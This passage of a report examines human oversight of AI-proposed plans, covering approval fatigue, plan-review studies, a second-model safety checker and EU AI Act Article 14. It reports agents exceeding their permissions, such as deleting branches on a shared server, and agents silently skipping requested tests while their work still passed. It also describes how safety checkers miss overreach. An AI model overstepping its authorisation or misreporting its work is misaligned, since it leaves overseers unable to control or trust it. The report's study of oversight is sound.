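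Whether the developer is also liable is much less settled. A person who deliberately encourages a crime can often be guilty of an offense too. A model can't be prosecuted, and its developer will rarely have intended the suggestion, so claims against developers tend to rest on negligence or a defective product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2025 that product claims could proceed insofar as they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. That distinction is hard to apply to a harmful proposal, which is an idea but may also result from a defect in the model's training. The parties later agreed to settle, so the case did not resolve the question.

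Developers can argue that the user's free decision to commit a crime comes between the model's words and the harm, and that no company can foresee every conversation. They can also argue that broad liability would make models refuse a lot of harmless work. These arguments are fairly strong in the espionage case, where the operators lied to the model to get its help. They are weaker when the model brings up the harm itself, because a user who never asked for a violent suggestion did not trick the model into making it, and only the developer can make such suggestions less common.

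A court would want to see the messages that came before the suggestion. "Use a gun" answers the user's question if they had asked for ways to hurt someone, but it introduces the idea of violence if they had only complained about an insurance bill. News reports tend to quote the chatbot's reply and leave out what the user had just written.

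## How to arrange oversight of plans the model proposes

Oversight has to work while the user can still change the plan, unlike a court, which works out who introduced an idea after the harm has happened. If the model wrote the plan, the user needs a view of the goal that doesn't come from the model, alternatives to compare, enough time, and the power to refuse. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) has a similar list for AI agents, including an independent basis for judgment and the ability to stop an action. It argues that a person in the loop has no meaningful control if they see the wrong evidence or get involved only after the agent has made the change.

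The charity manager had time and the power to refuse, but no alternatives except the model's and no independent view of the goal.

### What people lose by only watching

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explains why someone who only monitors a machine becomes worse at monitoring it. The paper is mostly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch for faults and take over when one occurred. Operators learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing what happens. They also need to know its current state, which is why some manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. People who only watch get neither the practice nor the knowledge of the plant's current state, yet they have to take over when the plant is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual.

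Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Some plants made operators keep a log, but, as Bainbridge notes, "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Users can likewise click "approve" without noticing what is in the plan.

An operator who follows a computer's advice gets no practice at working out what to do. Bainbridge reports a concern that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills they had gained through manual control, and that later generations would lack those skills. Similarly, someone who has only ever approved a model's fundraising campaigns may fail to spot a bad one that a manager who has run several would probably catch.

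Some recent evidence suggests that this knowledge matters. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, 15% of the sessions that ran into trouble ended in verified success when the user seemed an expert in the subject, compared with 4% when the user seemed a novice. A model judged both expertise and success from the transcripts, so the figures are rough.

Unlike an industrial plant operator, who may have seconds to respond, the charity manager can think about a plan overnight. Bainbridge concludes that people can be "impressive problem solvers" when they aren't under time pressure. Reviewing a plan beforehand therefore makes better use of a person than watching the model carry it out.

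### What people approve

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). To judge any high approval rate, we need to know what people do with bad requests.

In an Anthropic study with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but that doesn't explain why they refused less often later in the session.

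Many people respond to constant approval requests by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. New users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users approve fewer steps individually but interrupt more often during complex tasks, as Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports, so they haven't stopped paying attention.

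People seem to take plans more seriously than requests for permission. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Many of the rejected plans may only be requests for revision, but even these suggest that the user has read some of the plan.

Users may still only skim the plans. For *WAYPOINT* (2026), Felder, Cena and Chen interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans that coding agents show them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to check the result or could undo it. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Another skipped a section that would later have saved them half an hour. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them from one company. *Plans They Abandon,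 Reports They Author* (2026) summarizes their accounts as spot-checking rather than full review.

People also tend to pay the least attention where the model has decided the most. In Anthropic's coding sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions on average. When Claude made more than 80% of them, it took about 16 actions for each message from the user, compared with about eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions.

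### Start with the user's goal and limits

The simplest remedy is for the user to write down what they want, and what the model must not do, before asking for a plan. The charity manager might write, "Get donations back to last year's level by spring, don't contact anyone who has asked us to stop, and don't claim anything we can't prove." The manager can then judge the plan by a standard that didn't come from the model.

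The approval screen should repeat those words. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's requests. In one example, the user has said that an auditor may receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The request looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the file from raw invoices.

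Each group of 20 people saw a different screen, and half of the requests broke the user's rules.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
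| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two screens contained the same facts, and after adjustment the difference between them could have been due to chance. The limits and the log appeared together, so nobody can tell how much the limits contributed. Real users also see far fewer bad requests than these volunteers did, which probably makes them less watchful.

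Limits are less useful if they only tell the model to ask. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as adding travel insurance for $12 or posting publicly that the user was traveling. One group decided whether to approve each action individually. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

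The people who set rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, while those who approved every action individually blocked about 60%. This was mostly because few of the rules settled anything in advance. People chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant then asked about an unrequested action, they said yes two-thirds of the time. Every private-information action that day was unrequested, so choosing "never" would not have blocked anything they wanted done, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. The people who set rules still felt in control, much like the people who wrote essays with slanted suggestions.

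Yan can't say why people with rules approved so many requests. Some may have felt their rules had already dealt with the danger. Others may have wanted the insurance, since the study defined overreach by the task, not by what people liked. The lesson for the charity is to include at least one limit that decides a matter in advance, such as "never contact people who have opted out", instead of asking the model to check each time.

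### Let the user draft first

A person who knows the goal can still get stuck on the first plan they see. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls this anchoring bias, where people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The pilots who kept returning to the computer's route between the storms seem to have done something similar.

Researchers were testing remedies before agents became common. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) studied "cognitive forcing", designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. Some participants had to make a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong recommendations compared with showing the recommendation and an explanation. Participants gave the lowest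 ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared veterinary radiologists who saw an AI's reading of an X-ray from the start with those who had to record a provisional answer first. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording an answer first therefore makes people more independent of the AI but not necessarily more accurate.

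Neither study involved plans, and a plan takes much longer to draft than an answer about an X-ray, but the user probably needs to write only a few lines first. If the manager writes "phone our ten biggest donors, and look at what we spend on printing" before opening the chat, there is already an alternative to the AI's proposal besides doing nothing. In the setter model, having that alternative keeps the proposal closer to what the user wants.

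People who have no ideas for a plan can't draft one, and they are often the ones who most need the model's help. They could instead write down what they think is causing the problem. For example, a manager might write, "I think people are giving less because of the cost of living." The manager can then ask the model to check this claim, and can more easily notice if the model starts solving a different problem.

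### Show alternatives and their weaknesses

The model should offer options that differ in kind, rather than three versions of one email campaign, and give the strongest reason against each. One option should be to do nothing.

Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, a review tool that does some of this. Each plan lists its assumptions and the evidence for them, and explains the main decisions along with the alternatives the agent rejected. Reviewers can comment on any part or reject an assumption. Sixteen developers each planned one new feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

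With Waypoint, developers made 83 separate comments and requests, compared with 54 in the ordinary mode. They asked for tests or evidence 20 times instead of 6, and corrected or added to what the software should do 15 times instead of 7. They also felt more in control (4.13 against 3.25 on a five-point scale). They were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan, but did no better on a short quiz about the software and the plan. The quiz had only three questions and 16 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement in understanding.

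*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that, in three user studies, people missed errors when they read long lists of an agent's actions. A new display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. The researchers suspect that green check marks contributed, because the system sometimes marked a requirement as met when it wasn't.

Reasons against a plan could mislead in the same way if the model chooses weak ones. "Some donors may not open the email" sounds candid but wouldn't change anyone's mind, whereas "Nobody has checked whether these people meant to stop giving" might. A useful test is whether the objection, if true, would make the user choose a different option. No study in this report separates the effect of such objections from that of the other features of a review screen, so the main evidence for them comes from the pilots and writers who judged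 a proposal without thinking of what it left out.

### Ask at a few consequential steps

If users' attention is limited, designers should direct it to the decisions that matter most. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. It also finds that users get the most information when approving plans and file edits, and the least when approving single commands, the most common kind of request. A message like "Allow this action?" with no context leaves the user "essentially guessing".

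Approving the whole plan once isn't always enough, because an agent can follow a good plan badly. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights or paying a credit card bill. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could check each action as it happened, some could do both, and some could do neither. When the task was to plan a trip to Japan, the agent's plan was fine, but it often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could check its actions got the right result 22–23% of the time, compared with 3–6% for those who couldn't.

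Checks work best before later steps depend on the result. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested a model that chose when to ask for confirmation partway through a task, based on how often the agent made mistakes. Of 48 participants, 39 preferred this to a single check at the end. It also took less time overall, mostly because people caught early errors before the agent built on them. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) similarly proposes that the agent must ask about any consequential choice a plan leaves open before doing work that depends on it.

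A step is worth a separate approval if it is hard to undo, costs money, affects other people or determines what comes next. In the charity's email campaign, those steps are deciding whom to contact, agreeing on the text and sending the first batch. The manager doesn't need to approve how the model sorts a spreadsheet. Even when the manager sees a problem, she may not correct it well. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites a comparison of oversight strategies in which the choice of strategy affected how many problem actions people saw more than how well they corrected them.

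### Ask again when the scope changes

Approval of one plan doesn't cover a different one. Felder and colleagues recommend asking for approval again whenever the scope, the assumptions or the evidence changes. If the manager agreed to email 400 former donors and the model finds another 300 addresses in an old spreadsheet, the model should ask before using them, even though the goal and the text of the email are the same.

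The scope of an earlier approval can be unclear. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code. The agent started to delete copies on a shared server, though the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had taken routine instructions as wider permission than anyone had given them.

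An agent can also leave out parts of a plan without anyone noticing. Felder and colleagues had agents carry out all 32 plans that developers had accepted, then traced 51 specific requests the developers had added. The agents followed 31 of 33 in the Waypoint plans but only 11 of 18 in the ordinary ones. Most of the failures were tests or final checks that the agents never ran. All 32 versions of the software still passed the researchers' own tests, so a user who looked only at those results wouldn't have known that requests had been missed. The user therefore needs a list of what the agent changed or left out after the work is done.

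### What the extra care costs

Developers spent an average of 18.0 minutes reviewing and revising a plan with Waypoint, compared with 8.2 in the ordinary mode. The agents then took 21.7 minutes to carry out a Waypoint plan instead of 15.0, and cost $4.15 instead of $3.29. The extra time and money are well spent on a feature that many people will rely on, but wasted on a small fix. One developer said they would use Waypoint for a new feature but not for a small bug.

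Involving the user can also make a plan worse. In the experiment by He and colleagues, letting people edit plans slightly lowered the plans' average quality and increased mental effort and frustration. The clearest harm came in a simple alarm-setting task, where the agent's original plan was perfect. It succeeded 89–95% of the time if people left it alone, but only 75–82% of the time if they could edit it. Editing helped in a currency task, where the agent had combined two transactions in one step and then carried out only one. Of the people who could edit that plan, 10–13% succeeded, compared with none of those who couldn't.

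People trusted flawed plans too readily, even after looking at them. Three of the six original plans had flaws, and 79–97% of the people who couldn't edit the flawed plans trusted them. Being able to edit plans didn't significantly improve people's judgment about which ones to trust.

The agent in this experiment ran on GPT-3.5, an old model. A current model would make fewer mistakes, leaving users with fewer to fix and more chances to spoil a good plan. But the experiment gave everyone a fixed task with a correct answer, so it could measure whether people found errors, not whether they changed a plan to suit themselves. The charity manager's task has no single correct answer. Changing the plan to phone donors instead of emailing them might raise less money and still be right if the manager cares about keeping in touch with them.

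The amount of drafting, comparing and checking should therefore depend on the stakes. A fundraising strategy that will shape the charity's year warrants all three, but a thank-you note hardly does. People will also abandon a process they find annoying, like the users who turned off their coding agent's requests.

### Should a second model check the plan?

If people are poor at catching dangerous commands, another model could catch them instead. Anthropic made this the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. In auto mode, a separate model checks each action that could do real damage and blocks the risky ones. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that it would have let through, so having both check would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

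Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and the study used clearly dangerous commands. The checker made more mistakes on harder cases. In an earlier Anthropic test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that had exceeded what the user had allowed. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic says the system shouldn't replace careful human review when the stakes are high.

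The checker sees what the user wrote and what the agent is about to do. Unlike most users, it doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. It also treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. It counts "Can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction, so the charity manager's "What should I do?" wouldn't authorize any emails.

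The main objection to having a second model check plans is that it moves the judgment even further from the user. Yan points out that an automated checker makes the individual decisions that users haven't specified. The user then supervises one model that supervises another, and gets even less practice at judging plans. Bainbridge raised a similar problem with alarm systems, asking who notices when the alarm isn't working.

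How serious this is depends on what the second model is checking, because a second model is a good way to enforce the user's limits but a poor way to choose the user's goals. It can check whether an email list includes people who opted out, because the manager has already decided that it shouldn't. But whether the charity should be sending emails at all depends on what the manager wants, some of which may never have been written down, so the second model can't check that. In Yan's experiment, a third group had a model that handled some actions itself and referred the rest to the user. It referred all seven of the unrequested actions, and people approved 46% of those requests. The system worked if they knew what they were agreeing to, but if they were approving requests without reading them, a better checker wouldn't have helped.

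### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring and education. As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

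Article 14 also explicitly mentions automation bias, requiring that overseers be able to "remain aware" that they may rely on the system too much, especially when it makes recommendations for people to decide on. The requirement is worthwhile, but awareness is a weak remedy. The testers who approved dangerous commands knew somebody was evaluating them, though not on what. A warning on the screen could satisfy a narrow reading of the article without giving anyone an independent view of the goal or another option to compare. A separate article requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, which is closer to what Bainbridge wanted.

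These duties were due to take effect on August 2, 2026 for the uses listed in the Act. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The charity's assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk anyway, since the Act's list doesn't include fundraising.

Agents will make it harder to comply with oversight requirements. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that people can't easily monitor agents that act at superhuman speed, and that emergency stops and rollbacks may come too late for irreversible actions. It also warns that effective oversight can remove much of the reason to use an agent. Reviewing a plan before the agent starts avoids some of these problems, because people can read the plan at their own pace.

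### The charity's plan, arranged differently

Suppose the charity manager writes down the goal, the limits and two ideas: phoning the ten biggest donors and cutting printing costs. The manager also decides that success means matching last year's total by April. The manager asks the model for options only after doing this.

The model suggests emails, grants and an event, and compares them with the manager's own ideas. Its main objection to the emails is that nobody knows why people stopped giving. The manager asks it to check the payment records, and it finds that many donors' bank cards have expired. The manager decides to send a short message asking those donors to update their details, and approves the list, the text and a first batch of 20.

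| Part of the plan | In the original exchange | In the new arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Manager, narrowed by the model | Manager |
| Measure of success | Model | Manager |
| Options | Model | Both |
| Choice | Manager, on the model's recommendation | Manager, after comparing the options |
| Steps | Model | Model, within the manager's limits |
| Timing | Model | Model, within the manager's deadline |
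| Execution | Model | Model, with approval of the list, text and first batch |

The manager now supplies the measure of success and some of the options, as well as setting the goal and making the choice. The model still does most of the work, and its objection improved the plan. The model also decides the steps and timing, because the manager has no strong views about them and can easily change them.

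If the first batch goes well, the model might suggest asking for larger gifts in the remaining messages. That could be a good idea, but the manager agreed only to help people resume their old donations. The model should present the change as a new proposal and wait for an answer before sending the rest.
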